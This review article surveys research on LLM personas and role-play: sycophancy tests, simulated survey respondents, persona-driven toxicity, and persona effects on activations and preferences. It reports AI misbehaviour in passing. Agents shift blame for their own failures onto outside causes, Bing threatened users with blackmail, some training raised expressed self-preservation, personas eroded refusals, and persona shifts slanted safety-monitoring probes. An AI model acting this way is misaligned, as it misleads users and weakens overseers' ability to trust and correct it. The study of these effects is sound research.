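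The debate test can't distinguish good judgment from stubbornness. As *FIGS* (2026) points out, the user repeats the same disagreement and never gives a valid reason to change, so every change of position counts as a failure. A model that ignored all arguments would get a perfect score on this test, but on ChangeMyView it would miss every real change of mind and have a kappa of 0.

A persona doesn't reliably reduce a user's influence on a model. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), Fu, Meng and colleagues gave five models political personas. The personas changed the models' starting positions but had little effect on how far a user's opinion then moved those positions.

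### Who gets the blame

Roles can also change how a model explains a failure. People tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on those people, a pattern psychologists call actor-observer asymmetry. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested for this pattern in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks. They showed six models 200 records of failures whose cause was deliberately ambiguous. They changed only the system message, which told the model it was either the agent reviewing its own work or an outside auditor. The model then had to choose between an internal and an external cause.

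In 5% to 29% of cases where the agent had been working for a person, the models blamed something external when playing the actor but blamed the agent when playing the auditor. They did the reverse in 1% to 4% of cases. When two agents had worked together, the figures were 23% to 31% and 3% to 10%. GPT-5.1 was the most consistent model in the cases with a human user, blaming the agent in both roles 94% of the time.

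These cases have no correct answer, so they show that the role influences the judgment but not which role is more accurate. Li and colleagues also built tasks in which the agent failed for a known reason, either because it lacked the necessary evidence or because it reasoned badly from it. When a model considered the failure in both roles instead of reflecting once, its accuracy in identifying the cause changed by −1 to +8 percentage points. A small model they trained to reconcile the two views did better than all the models they prompted.

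The actor's role made these models more defensive, whereas the poster's role made the ChangeMyView models more willing to give up the poster's opinion. Playing a character therefore doesn't always make a model defend that character. This may be because the poster faces an opponent's argument, while the actor sees only a record of what went wrong. That would fit the accommodation explanation, but no experiment has varied this directly.

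Answering in role can be more accurate than predicting as an observer. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) tested both kinds of prompt on people's beliefs during wildfires, and the first-person prompt recovered the structure of those beliefs better. The paper attributes this to a model more readily reproducing human biases, such as unwarranted optimism, when it speaks as the person.

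## Choosing a prompt for simulated survey respondents

The best prompt for a simulated survey depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. *Necessary for What?* shows this most clearly because it scored the same simulated answers in three ways: as predictions of individuals, estimates of the whole sample's opinion, and comparisons between groups.

The study used 1,000 people who had answered a 2019 Pew survey on economic inequality and 1,513 Americans who had answered a 2023 survey on national identity from the International Social Survey Programme. For each question to be predicted, the prompt contained eight of the person's answers to other questions. The researchers varied the demographic profile that accompanied those answers. Some prompts included the person's own record of 15 facts, such as age, income and religion, or a shortened version of it. Others included another respondent's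 record, a stranger's record from census data, a synthetic persona, or no profile.

The team used a persona prompt that told the model to "Answer the final survey question as this respondent". They did not try asking the model to predict the respondent's answer from an outside perspective, so the study tests what information to give a persona but not whether to use one. For the eleven open models, the team computed a probability for every answer option instead of recording a single answer.

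The table gives the median open model's results on the Pew survey. The first two columns of numbers show the improvement over a prompt with the eight answers and no profile, so a negative number means the profile made the results worse.

| Profile added to the eight answers | Individual predictions | Population estimate (points) | Group differences reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 22.6% |
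| The person's own, 15 facts | +2.56 | +0.74 | 41.8% |
| The person's own, 10 facts | +2.50 | +1.07 | 40.0% |
| The person's own, 4 facts | +1.31 | +0.75 | 31.3% |
| Another respondent's, 10 facts | −1.95 | +0.38 | 10.7% |
| Census record, 10 facts | −1.44 | +0.81 | 12.9% |
| Synthetic persona, 4 facts | −1.49 | +0.77 | 18.0% |

The score for individual predictions is the Brier score, multiplied here by 100:

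Brier = Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to option i, and oᵢ is 1 for the option the person chose and 0 for the others. The population column gives total variation distance in percentage points. The last column covers 1,281 pairs of groups whose real answers differ by at least five points, with a 95% interval for the difference that excludes zero. A simulation reproduces a difference if its answers meet both conditions in the same direction.

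### A population share

No profile improved the population estimate much. With the eight answers alone, the models' distributions were 22 to 51 points from the real ones across the two surveys, and the person's own record brought the median model less than one point closer. A census record did about as well as the person's own. A regression trained on other people's answers to the same question missed by about 2 points.

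The way the team obtained the probabilities may explain part of these large errors. Meister and colleagues found that a model's probabilities for answer letters are much less accurate than the percentages it states, so a researcher who needs only a population share should probably switch to stated percentages before adding personal details. But this switch may not make a respondent's record more useful. Claude Haiku 5.5, the only model in *Necessary for What?* that stated its probabilities, gained only 0.4 points from the record. GPT-6.1 Terra gained the most, 2.5 points from the person's own record and 0.8 from another respondent's.

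Profiles helped far more when the researchers removed the eight earlier answers. Across seven models, the population estimate on the Pew survey then improved by a median of 10.24 points with the person's own profile and 10.21 with another respondent's. The gains are nearly equal mostly because, without earlier answers, exchanging profiles among respondents produces the same set of prompts in a different order, so the average answer hardly changes. A population estimate depends on the mix of profiles, and a researcher can take a realistic mix from census data without giving a model any respondent's record.

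Whether personas help also depends on how much people disagree. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* used six open models and four American and German surveys, taking from each survey the ten questions with the least disagreement and the ten with the most. The least divisive questions included whether Germans would object to unmarried couples as neighbours, while the most divisive included whether discrimination is the main reason for differences in jobs, income and housing between Black and white Americans.

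With personas, the simulated distributions were closer to the human ones on the divisive questions than on the others. The pattern reversed without personas. A model given no persona tends to repeat one answer, which is nearly right only when almost everybody agrees.

The study also compared six ways of choosing five facts for each persona. The best method used the five survey answers most strongly correlated with the answer to be predicted. Asking the models which facts mattered worked less well, and their choices often changed from one run to the next. The advantage may be smaller in practice, because the researchers computed the correlations from the same answers they were trying to predict. For a new question, a researcher would have to estimate the correlations from a similar older question or a small pilot survey.

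### A difference between groups

Group comparisons improved the most with the full record, but only when it was the respondent's own. In *Necessary for What?*, the respondent's own record nearly doubled the share of real group differences that the median model reproduced on the Pew survey, while another respondent's full record cut the share to 11.6%. The regression reproduced 82.2% of the differences when it used the respondent's own record.

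Shortening the profile mostly made comparisons less accurate when they used the missing facts. For example, the ten-fact version leaves out religion, and the median model reproduced 13% of religious differences, down from 23%. A researcher can therefore limit the prompt to the facts that define the groups in the analysis.

The team also checked whether the simulated differences came from the labels or from what the respondents had said. The answers produced with exchanged profiles reproduced 36% of the real differences on the Pew survey when grouped by the profile in the prompt, but only 12% when grouped by the respondents' true characteristics, compared with 27% for the regression.

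Income shows the pattern most clearly. Americans with household incomes of at least $100,000 are 45 percentage points more likely than those with $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. The simulated answers differed by 51 points between these two income labels, but by only 2 points between people who actually had those incomes. A common test of a simulated panel is whether it reproduces known differences between groups, and a model can pass much of that test by responding to the labels alone.

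Even with the right record, the models missed 55% of the real differences, and about one in nine of the differences they showed was in the wrong direction. They did much better on people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, than on attitudes. The median model reproduced 76% of the differences in circumstances and 22% of those in attitudes, compared with 92% and 77% for the regression. For example, Catholics were 34 percentage points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government has no responsibility to provide adequate retirement income, but in seven of the eleven models' answers, atheists were more likely to say so.

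Models varied widely around the median. On the Pew survey, the typical simulated difference was 0.85 times its real size in Gemma 4 31B but 0.04 times in Mistral 7B. Larger models did better, though even the best reproduced only about 60% of the differences.

### Why some studies find too much use of identity and others too little

Flattened differences between groups seem to contradict the exaggeration that Chen and colleagues and Bang and colleagues found. The choice of labels is one likely reason, since their most striking results concerned political views and party, and the 15 facts in *Necessary for What?* include neither. The form of the output probably matters too, because that study averaged the model's probabilities, which preserves slight preferences that single answers exaggerate.

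Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found an extreme case of underuse in Mistral-7B, a small base model. The study used Pew data on groups defined by two characteristics, such as age and party, and replaced the whole identity in the prompt. Robbani measured how much closer this brought the model's answers to those of the new group:

gain = W(answers for A, real answers of B) − W(answers for B, real answers of B)

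W is the Wasserstein distance, A is the original group and B is the new one. The average gain was about 0.004 and the average error was about 0.37, so changing the entire identity removed less than 2% of the error. In one example, the answers of people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 points, but the model's answers for the two groups differed by only 1.7.

The 2% figure understates the effect. The formula counts only movement towards the new group's real answers, so it leaves out even a large change in another direction. It also divides by the total error, which shrinks the result when a model is wrong about everybody. In the age example, the model reproduced about 15% of the real difference, which is still poor.

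The effect also varied with the characteristics used to define the group. On a second set of questions, replacing the identity moved the base model's predictions by an average of 3.2% of its error, and a chat version's by 3.9%. The base model's predictions moved by 9.2% for groups defined by race and political ideology, but by 1.0% for groups defined by education and income. This fits the idea that political labels move answers more than other labels do, though combinations that included party moved predictions by only 1.6% to 3.6%.

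The wording may also have contributed. Robbani prints four templates for describing a group, including a first-person one ("I am answering this survey") and a third-person one ("This survey respondent's"). The paper used these templates to study the model's internal representations. It does not print the full prompt for the identity swap, so it is unclear whether the model had to answer as a member of the group or about one. The paper also measured answers as probabilities for option letters, and written answers might have differed more.

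The model's weakness probably explains much of this, since a chat version of Mistral 7B was also among the models that flattened differences the most in *Necessary for What?*. Researchers can't assume that a newer model will also flatten differences, or that it will exaggerate them. They can check with little effort by swapping the label in a few prompts and comparing the change in the answers with a known human difference.

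Better prompting might not have helped this model much. Robbani examined its attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of a text. In some heads, the arrangement of the groups correlated with the real differences in opinion, by up to 0.63. Estimates read directly from one head were 21% to 31% closer to the survey results than the model's own answers. But on individual questions, these estimates barely reproduced the real order of the groups, and their error was larger than that from using the average of other groups' real answers to the question.

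### One person's answer

Once a model has seen some of a person's earlier answers, demographic facts add little. In *Necessary for What?*, adding the person's real demographic profile lowered the median model's Brier score by 3% on the Pew survey and 1% on the other survey, and the benefit shrank as the model saw more answers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-6.1 Terra gained about twice as much as the median open model. A wrong profile usually led to worse predictions than no profile, so a made-up persona is a poor substitute for predicting a real individual.

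Demographic facts did not reliably help in prompts without earlier answers either. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) used 31 World Values Survey questions and the records of 2,596 Americans. It compared a prompt that only asked the model to answer the question with one that listed up to eight facts about a respondent and told the model to answer from that person's point of view. The comparison therefore tests the combined effect of the facts and the instruction to adopt them.

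With the persona, Llama-2-13B's share of exact matches fell from 37.0% to 36.6%, and Qwen3-4B's rose from 39.1% to 39.8%. Neither change was statistically significant. Random guessing would have scored 27.3%. A second score, which gave credit for near misses, fell slightly for Llama and did not change for Qwen. Both models are small, and each prompt was run only once.

Results changed more on a few questions and in small groups than they did overall, which a study reporting only the overall score would miss. Among 13 people who had never had a job, for example, Llama's exact matches fell from 39.2% to 30.6%, though chance may explain some of this.

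These results are compatible with the benefit of personas on divisive questions. Taday Morocho and colleagues measured how often simulated answers matched each person's own, and personas can make the overall distribution of answers more realistic without improving that match.

A researcher who needs to predict individuals should look for information closely related to the question, such as the interviews and survey answers that Park and colleagues used. If other people have already answered the same question, the researcher should try a regression first. Huang and Lee found no detectable difference in individual agreement between prompts that used "you" and prompts that used "the respondent".

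Detailed prompts also make people easier to identify. In the Pew sample, four demographic facts singled out 0.1% of respondents and eight survey answers singled out 18%, but combining them singled out 90%. Removing a name is therefore not enough to make a prompt anonymous, which matters most when the model runs on another company's computers. European data protection law limits the use of personal data to what a purpose requires, and gives extra protection to information about religion and ethnic origin. The models in *Necessary for What?* distorted group differences the most on these same characteristics.

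### The effect of an experimental treatment

Researchers also use simulated respondents to estimate the effect of a message or a change of wording. A simulation can get this effect right even if it gets the level of support wrong. For example, if a message raises real support from 40% to 50% and simulated support from 60% to 70%, the effect is 10 points in both cases.

In an encouraging early result from 2024, Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond to the materials from 70 survey experiments. They calculated treatment effects from these responses instead of asking the model directly how large each effect would be, and the calculated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. A correlation shows whether larger predicted effects go with larger real ones, but it would still be 0.85 if every prediction were twice as large.

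A newer test with several participant prompts was less encouraging. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 12 classic experiments on topics such as framing, trust and first impressions, and ran them with ten models. Each simulated study kept the original's sample size. The models answered trial by trial as participants and were not asked to predict a study's result. The team then ran the original statistical tests on the responses.

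The task instructions stayed the same, and only the description of the participant changed. The first version had no description. The others told the model it was a human participant in a psychological study, then added demographic facts, and finally a backstory.

The main score estimates the probability that the simulated and human data support the same conclusion. In its simplest form it is

agreement = πₕπₛ + (1 − πₕ)(1 − πₛ)

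where πₕ is the probability that the effect exists given the human data and πₛ is the same probability given the simulated data. The version the team used also gives a score near zero when the simulated effect runs in the wrong direction. The table shows the average over the ten models.

| Description of the participant | Agreement with human conclusions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.382 |
| Human participant | 0.373 |
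| Human participant with demographic facts | 0.415 |
| The same, with a backstory | 0.418 |

Telling the model to act as a human participant did not help on average. Giving it demographic facts improved on the blank prompt in nine of the ten models, but the gain was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Paraphrasing the prompts changed scores by up to 0.088, more than twice the average gain from demographic facts. Backstories raised the score by more than 0.05 in two models and lowered it by as much in two others.

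The simulations also failed to show which effects are large. Across models and prompts, the correlation between simulated and human effect sizes was at most 0.31. On a score that also penalises effects of the wrong size, the best combination of model and prompt reached 0.265. Perfect simulations would score only about 0.93, because the human results contain random error.

These correlations are not directly comparable with the 0.85 from GPT-4, because Liu and colleagues combined games, judgement tasks and social experiments, while Hewitt and colleagues used survey experiments. The difference still shows that success in simulating one kind of experiment is little reason to trust a simulation of another.

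The newer test does not show whether a direct forecast would be more accurate either. The models failed to reproduce the results of the classic studies, but they mostly recognised the studies, so asking for the results would have tested memory rather than prediction. A fair comparison would need experiments newer than the model's training data, and would use the same materials to simulate participants and to ask for the average effect.

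### What to report and what to check

Companies such as Toluna and Qualtrics already sell simulated survey panels, and the Pew Research Center tested simulated versions of its own panelists in 2026. Its report has the title *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers? Not Really*. Readers of such results need enough detail to tell which request produced them. A study should report at least:

- the full prompt, including whether the model answered as a person or about one
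- the exact version of the model, its temperature and the number of runs
- whether the distribution came from single answers, token probabilities or stated percentages
- where the profiles came from, and which real answers the researchers used to write the prompts or choose the facts in them
- the share of unusable replies and how the researchers treated them

A simulation also needs testing against real answers for each purpose it will serve. *Necessary for What?* proposes an audit on questions that people have already answered:

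1. Decide which estimates the study will report and how accurate each has to be.
2. Run the simulation with earlier answers alone, with each person's own profile and with exchanged profiles.
3. Sort the answers from the exchanged profiles by the label in the prompt and by the respondents' true characteristics, and compare both results with a regression.
4. Count the group differences that the simulation reproduces, misses and reverses, separately for each characteristic and type of question.
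5. Among the prompts that are accurate enough, choose the one that reveals the least about respondents.

Taday Morocho and colleagues recommend reporting results from a matched prompt without a persona, along with results for individual questions and subgroups. Another useful comparison for subgroups is a forecast that gives every group the overall distribution of answers.

Anthis and colleagues name five problems that researchers still have to solve: too little diversity, systematic bias, sycophancy, "alienness" and poor generalisation to new settings. Alienness means a model can give accurate answers for reasons unlike a person's. The income example fits, since the simulated gap was close to the real one but depended on the label instead of the respondent.

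Such problems also limit what an audit can establish. The audit uses old questions, and the researchers who proposed it warn that models may rely on labels even more when the questions are new. If no prompt is accurate enough, they suggest collecting a small set of human answers to the new question to correct the simulation. For example, if the simulation overstates support by 8 points among 200 randomly chosen people who gave real answers, the researcher can subtract 8 points from the overall simulated figure. The margin of error then depends largely on those 200 people, however many respondents the model simulates.

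## Role-play safety: speaking as a character and describing one

Outside surveys, companies give chatbots names and personalities, and users ask them to play friends, partners and historical figures. Telling a model to be someone can change the opinions it gives, but it can also make the model more likely to insult people and alter its internal associations between ideas. Asking the model to describe the same character instead might avoid these effects, but the main experiments don't test this because they compare a persona with no persona.

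### Characters without beliefs

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as a model that plays characters. The simplest chatbot is a base model whose input begins with a hidden script that introduces a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue. When the user asks a question, the model continues the script with something such an assistant would plausibly say. The assistant is therefore a character too, and Shanahan and colleagues deny that the model has an authentic voice beneath the character.

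They compare the model to a performer in improvised theatre, because it doesn't settle on one character in advance. In twenty questions, for example, a chatbot that agrees to think of an object doesn't pick one. It only keeps its answers consistent with each other, and if the player regenerates the final reply, the chatbot may reveal a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. The prompt "You are a Republican" similarly fits many possible Republicans, and each sentence of the conversation rules some out.

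A conversation can also lead the model to play a character that nobody planned. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot reported that it had threatened to blackmail them or claimed to be in love with them. Shanahan and colleagues point out that the training text is full of rejected lovers and of fictional AIs that attack people to protect themselves. A user can steer the model towards either role without meaning to.

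In their account, a chatbot might state something false for three reasons. It may be making things up, in which case regenerating the reply gives a range of different answers. It may be playing an honest character with outdated information, in which case the same error tends to come back. Or it may be playing a deceiver, such as a car dealer who lies to each buyer only about what that buyer doesn't know. Comparing the dealer's conversations with different buyers would expose the deception.

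A model given a persona prompt to play someone who distrusts vaccines may say that vaccines are dangerous. This could be a good simulation of that person, but it is bad medical information. Checks such as regenerating the reply can't show whether the model got a fact wrong or portrayed a mistaken person correctly. With a perspective-taking prompt, the model can report the belief and add in the same answer that the evidence contradicts it.

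On this account, both requests involve role-play, but with different speakers. The persona prompt has the model speak as the Republican instead of as the assistant. The perspective-taking prompt has it describe the Republican while still speaking as the assistant, with whatever habits of accuracy and caution the assistant's training has given it. This is a reason to expect descriptions to be safer, though it depends on how well the company has trained the assistant.

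This account is about base models, and Shanahan and colleagues consider it unclear how far it applies to chat models, which are trained further on human judgements. They suggest that the distinction between the model and its characters may start to break down with this training. They also cite an experiment by Perez and colleagues in which some forms of this training made models express a desire for self-preservation more often.

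The account does not make role-play harmless either. A model that can send email or use a bank account can do real damage while playing a character. If it plays a swindler and someone sends it money, that person has still lost the money, even though the swindler was only a role.

### Toxic language from an assigned speaker

*Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023), an early study, showed how much a persona could change a chatbot's language. It gave 90 personas to the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI offered in March 2023, and used the system message to tell the model to speak exactly like each persona and copy its style. The personas included politicians, journalists, athletes and dictators, as well as generic characters such as "a good person" and "a bad person".

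The model then commented on 123 subjects, such as countries, religions and professions. Most of the analysis used prompts that asked for something negative. Software rated the toxicity of each reply from 0 to 1, and the team kept the highest of five ratings for each combination of persona and subject. They also measured how often the model replied instead of refusing. In a second task, the model completed phrases taken from existing text, once per phrase.

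| Persona | Toxicity of comments | Replied instead of refusing | Toxicity of completed phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% | 0.09 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% | 0.09 |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 38% | 0.11 |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% | 0.42 |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 52% | 0.11 |
| Politicians in democracies | 0.18 | 59% | 0.12 |
| Athletes | 0.24 | 55% | 0.15 |
| Journalists | 0.29 | 70% | 0.15 |
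| Dictators | 0.40 | 86% | 0.16 |

A model told to be a bad person predictably wrote nasty things when asked for them. The middle rows are more informative. As a businessperson, the model was hardly more toxic than usual, but it replied four times as often. "A normal person" nearly tripled the reply rate, even though this persona has no particular views to express. The personas therefore weakened the model's tendency to refuse as well as changing what it wrote. The instruction to copy a style can't fully explain this, because "a good person" came with the same instruction and barely raised the rate.

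The real people on the list raised toxicity much less when the model only had to complete phrases. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, since the highest of five ratings will usually exceed a single rating, but the request for negative remarks probably mattered too. The table therefore shows how the personas responded when asked for negative remarks, and is a poor guide to how they would behave in ordinary conversation.

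Personas of real people also create a risk that Deshpande and colleagues describe as potential defamation. Speaking as Steve Jobs, the model called the European Union "a bureaucratic nightmare" and made many other statements that Jobs is not known to have made. A reader who saw the passage without the prompt could mistake it for a quotation.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because OpenAI has replaced the model many times and the rates don't apply to its successors. The experiment also had no condition in which the model described what a dictator or journalist would say about a subject, so it shows that some personas were more dangerous than no persona, but not whether they were more dangerous than descriptions. Identity personas have also produced stereotypes in answer to neutral questions, so the problem is not limited to requests for insults.

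### Considering an audience

Another experiment seems to show the opposite effect, in which thinking about other people made a model's language less toxic. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Walking in Others’ Shoes*, tested a method with three steps:

1. The model writes a reply, then imagines that someone will post it publicly and lists five kinds of people who might read it.
2. The model considers how the reply would affect each of these readers.
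3. The model revises the reply once, using what it wrote in the second step.

The second step had two versions, both adapted from the instructions of Batson et al. The model was asked to imagine how each reader would feel in one version and to imagine being that reader in the other.

The team tested GPT-3.5 and GLM-3, a Chinese commercial model, on 1,604 phrases that often lead to toxic completions. Each model completed every phrase 25 times. The table gives the highest toxicity rating among the 25 completions, averaged over the phrases.

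| Method | GPT-3.5 | GLM-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to avoid toxic language | 0.167 | 0.218 |
| The same, then a request to revise | 0.117 | 0.158 |
| Revision using ratings from a toxicity detector | 0.069 | 0.110 |
| Revision after imagining how readers feel | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Revision after imagining being the readers | 0.044 | 0.105 |

Asking the model to consider readers' reactions reduced toxicity more than simply asking it to revise, so the second attempt alone can't explain the improvement. The imagined reactions gave the model specific complaints to address. Human raters' average toxicity rating for GPT-3.5 also fell, from 2.40 to about 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, with either version of the method.

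Comparing these results with those of Deshpande and colleagues can't show that playing a character makes a model toxic and taking an outside view makes it polite, because the experiments differed in other ways. Both teams used GPT-3.5 and phrases from the same collection, but Deshpande and colleagues changed who was speaking and scored the first reply. Xu and colleagues kept the speaker the same, prompted the model to consider who was listening, and scored a revised reply. A model playing a persona could also go through Xu and colleagues' three steps, and a model describing a dictator's views could skip them.

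The experiments also differ in ways that affect the numbers. Xu and colleagues kept only phrases that had already led GPT-3.5 to write fairly toxic text, and they used different software to rate the results.

Xu and colleagues' study contains the closest thing to a matched comparison. Its two versions used the same procedure and differed only in whether the model imagined a reader's feelings or imagined being the reader. This made almost no difference to the results, which differed by no more than 0.006 in either model. However, the final text was always the model's own revised reply, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when the user sees the character's words.

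The evidence on bias is weaker. Xu and colleagues used software to rate how positive the models' texts about different groups were. In GPT-3.5, the first version hardly changed the spread between texts about men and women, from 0.034 to 0.031, while the second reduced it to 0.0004. But the second version also raised the average rating from 0.27 to 0.80, on a scale that ends at 1. The model was now praising everyone, which leaves little room for differences between groups and doesn't prove that it had stopped using stereotypes. The team also notes that many of the texts behind the bias scores may contain no real bias.

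### How a persona rearranges associations

A persona can affect a model's internal processing before the model generates any text. *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) examined how political personas affect the associations between words and concepts inside eight chat models. The main analysis used Llama 3.1 8B.

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called an activation. In this model the list has 4,096 numbers, which we can think of as a position in a space with that many dimensions. Words with related meanings tend to lie in similar directions. The team measured the associations as follows:

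1. They put each of 9,493 common English words into five prompts, such as one asking what the word means to the model. They recorded the activation at the end of each prompt, about three quarters of the way through the layers, and averaged the five to get the word's position.
2. They built 33 scales, such as good–bad and soft–hard. For each scale, they took ten pairs of opposite words and averaged the differences between their positions.
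3. They measured how closely each word's position, and each of the other scales, pointed in the direction of a given scale.

The direction of a scale is

d = (1/10) Σ (hⱼ⁺ − hⱼ⁻)

where hⱼ⁺ and hⱼ⁻ are the positions of the two opposite words in pair j. The measure in the third step is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

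The team repeated all of this under four conditions: no system message, or instructions to respond as a helpful AI assistant, an American liberal Democrat or an American conservative Republican. They then checked whether the words closest to the "liberal" end of one scale were also closest to the "good" end of another.

| System message | Correlation between "liberal" and "good" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02 |
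| Helpful AI assistant | 0.21 |
| Liberal Democrat | 0.75 |
| Conservative Republican | −0.79 |

Without a persona, the two scales were unrelated. A one-sentence instruction made "liberal" nearly a synonym for "good" across the whole vocabulary, and the opposite instruction reversed this association.

The personas changed more than approval of one's own side. With the liberal persona, "collective" as opposed to "individual" pointed towards "strong", "successful" and "good", with similarities of 0.29 to 0.38, but these similarities almost disappeared with the conservative persona. "Hard" as opposed to "soft" pointed towards "good" with the conservative persona (0.29) but not with the liberal one.

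The eight models, which range from 4 to 70 billion parameters, changed in much the same way between the liberal and conservative personas. For each of the 528 possible pairs of the 33 scales, the team subtracted the similarity under the conservative persona from the similarity under the liberal one. The average correlation between models' lists of differences was 0.84.

They made the same comparison with much simpler word models trained separately on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. The average correlation was 0.64, so the personas' associations resemble those in text that partisans produce. This is some evidence against the idea that a political persona only copies what opponents imagine. But journalists and campaign staff wrote most of that text, and their associations may be sharper than those of ordinary voters. The correlation also doesn't depend on the size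 of the differences, so the personas could still exaggerate them.

The new associations also affected the models' answers. Kozlowski and colleagues pushed Llama's activations along one scale and measured how its judgements on the other scales changed. Under the conservative persona, these changes correlated at 0.74 with that persona's own associations, 0.64 with the assistant's and 0.57 with the liberal persona's. The liberal persona showed the same pattern. The assistant's associations still predicted the changes fairly well, so a persona alters the model's existing associations between concepts rather than replacing them.

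The rearrangement matters for safety because developers look for signs of dishonesty or harm in a model's activations. When the model adopted a persona in these experiments, truth and morality classifiers trained without one became politically slanted on controversial statements, though they stayed mostly accurate on ordinary ones.

Earlier work usually treated a persona as a single direction in the model's activations. *Persona Vectors* (2025) uses such directions to monitor and control character traits, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) places a model's current character on a scale defined by its default assistant persona. Kozlowski and colleagues cite both papers, but their results suggest that a single direction describes a persona incompletely, because the relations between other concepts also change.

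None of the four conditions had the model merely describe how a conservative sees the world, so the study can't show that description would leave the associations unchanged. To predict accurately what "collective" means to a conservative, a model may have to use the same associations it uses to play one.

The change might even come from the mention of a party and not from the instruction to adopt its views. Fu and colleagues found that mentioning politics in a prompt can influence a model without any role-play. They asked 13 models to comment on a neutral news item and, in one condition, added a description of the user's political type to the system message. Some models were especially prone to shift their comments in response, even when the user had expressed no opinion. A system message such as "The user wants to know how an American conservative Republican would respond" would ask for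 the party's view without telling the model to adopt it. Measuring the same words under this message would show how much of the rearrangement depends on role-play.

### Preferences that change with the character

A persona can also reverse what a model treats as desirable. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly had two models choose between pairs of tasks, and used the choices to estimate how strongly each model favoured each task. They then trained a probe, a simple program that predicts these preferences from a model's activations. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the actual preferences at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B.

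The team applied Gemma's probe to 500 harmful tasks and a harmless version of each. With no persona, it scored the harmful tasks 4.52 points lower on average than the harmless ones, but with an "evil" persona, it scored them 1.15 points higher. A similar probe that used only the conversation text, not Gemma's activations, still scored the harmless tasks higher. The reversal therefore reflects something in how Gemma processed the tasks, not just the different wording.

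The same probe, trained only on the assistant, worked to some extent for other characters. It predicted the evil persona's preferences with a weak but positive correlation of 0.24, even though those preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's. The personas seem to share part of the mechanism that marks an option as attractive while differing in what they find attractive. The probe also responded to much milder instructions, such as telling the model that it adores cheese, which raised the probe's ratings of tasks about cheese. The reversal is therefore an extreme case of an effect that ordinary prompts also have.

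Gilg and colleagues also looked for preferences that stay the same whichever character the model plays. Such preferences might exist if, as some people suspect, a single hidden agent plays every persona. The team found no clear evidence of them. This fits Shanahan and colleagues' view that there is no true voice behind the characters, but failing to find hidden preferences in a few models doesn't rule them out.

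If a persona changes which options a model favours, it could affect decisions unrelated to the conversation's apparent subject. This would matter most for AI agents, which choose their own next steps. A model that only predicts what an evil character would choose might keep the assistant's preferences, and the same probe could test this.

### What OpenAI's rules cover

Developers try to set limits on role-play through written rules and training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out public instructions for the company's models, including a "chain of command" for reconciling conflicting instructions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI wants its models to follow the chain even when some people might disagree with the result. The chain includes the Model Spec and applicable instructions from the company, from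 developers who build products on its models, and from users. A request to play a character is therefore one more instruction in the chain, and the others still apply while the model plays the character.

The commentator Zvi reviews a major 2025 revision of OpenAI's rules for its models in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. One rule is that models should not lie, and another is that they should present perspectives from any point on an opinion spectrum. The second rule fits well with describing a viewpoint, because a model can set out the conservative case on a subject without claiming to believe it.

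The rule against lying is harder to apply to a persona. A statement is a lie only if the speaker offers it as sincere, so an actor on stage isn't lying. When a user has asked for a character, both sides know that the character's statements are a performance. That understanding can fail if a company chose the persona without telling the user, or if the user publishes the reply without the prompt. A user may also step outside the story to ask a serious question, such as whether a medicine is safe, and then needs an answer from the assistant instead of the character.

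OpenAI's rules for users under 18 treat some role-play as risky in itself. Its safeguards guide the model to take extra care with romantic or sexualised role-play and with subjects such as self-harm, dangerous activities and body image. According to GuardML's *OpenAI's Under-18 Principles*, a blog post that relays reporting by TechCrunch, the model should avoid immersive romantic role-play, first-person intimacy, and first-person sexual or violent role-play with minors. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a further update in August 2026 that clarified the principles on relationships between teenagers and the assistant and added a section on being clear about the model's capabilities and limits.

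The reference to the first person makes the same distinction as the one between a persona prompt and a description. One plausible reason is that a character who says "I love you" is addressing the teenager, unlike the characters in a summary of a love story. Shanahan and colleagues warn that a vulnerable user who attributes human feelings to a chatbot is open to emotional manipulation. But most of the subjects on OpenAI's list call for care whether or not the model is playing a character. A conversation about self-harm, for example, can be dangerous in either case.

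The rules describe how OpenAI intends its models to behave. They don't show how often the models follow them, or whether avoiding the first person protects teenagers better than other precautions would.

### What attribution can and cannot do

The main argument for describing a character is that the opinion stays attributed. Anyone who copies the sentence "Some conservatives think the European Union wastes money" copies the attribution with it, whereas a speech in the character's voice loses its attribution when it is separated from the prompt.

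An opinion is also easier to qualify when the assistant describes it than when the assistant voices it as a character. In a description, the assistant can add that the belief is false, that many members of the group reject it, or that the prediction is uncertain. In a role, it usually can't add these caveats without breaking character.

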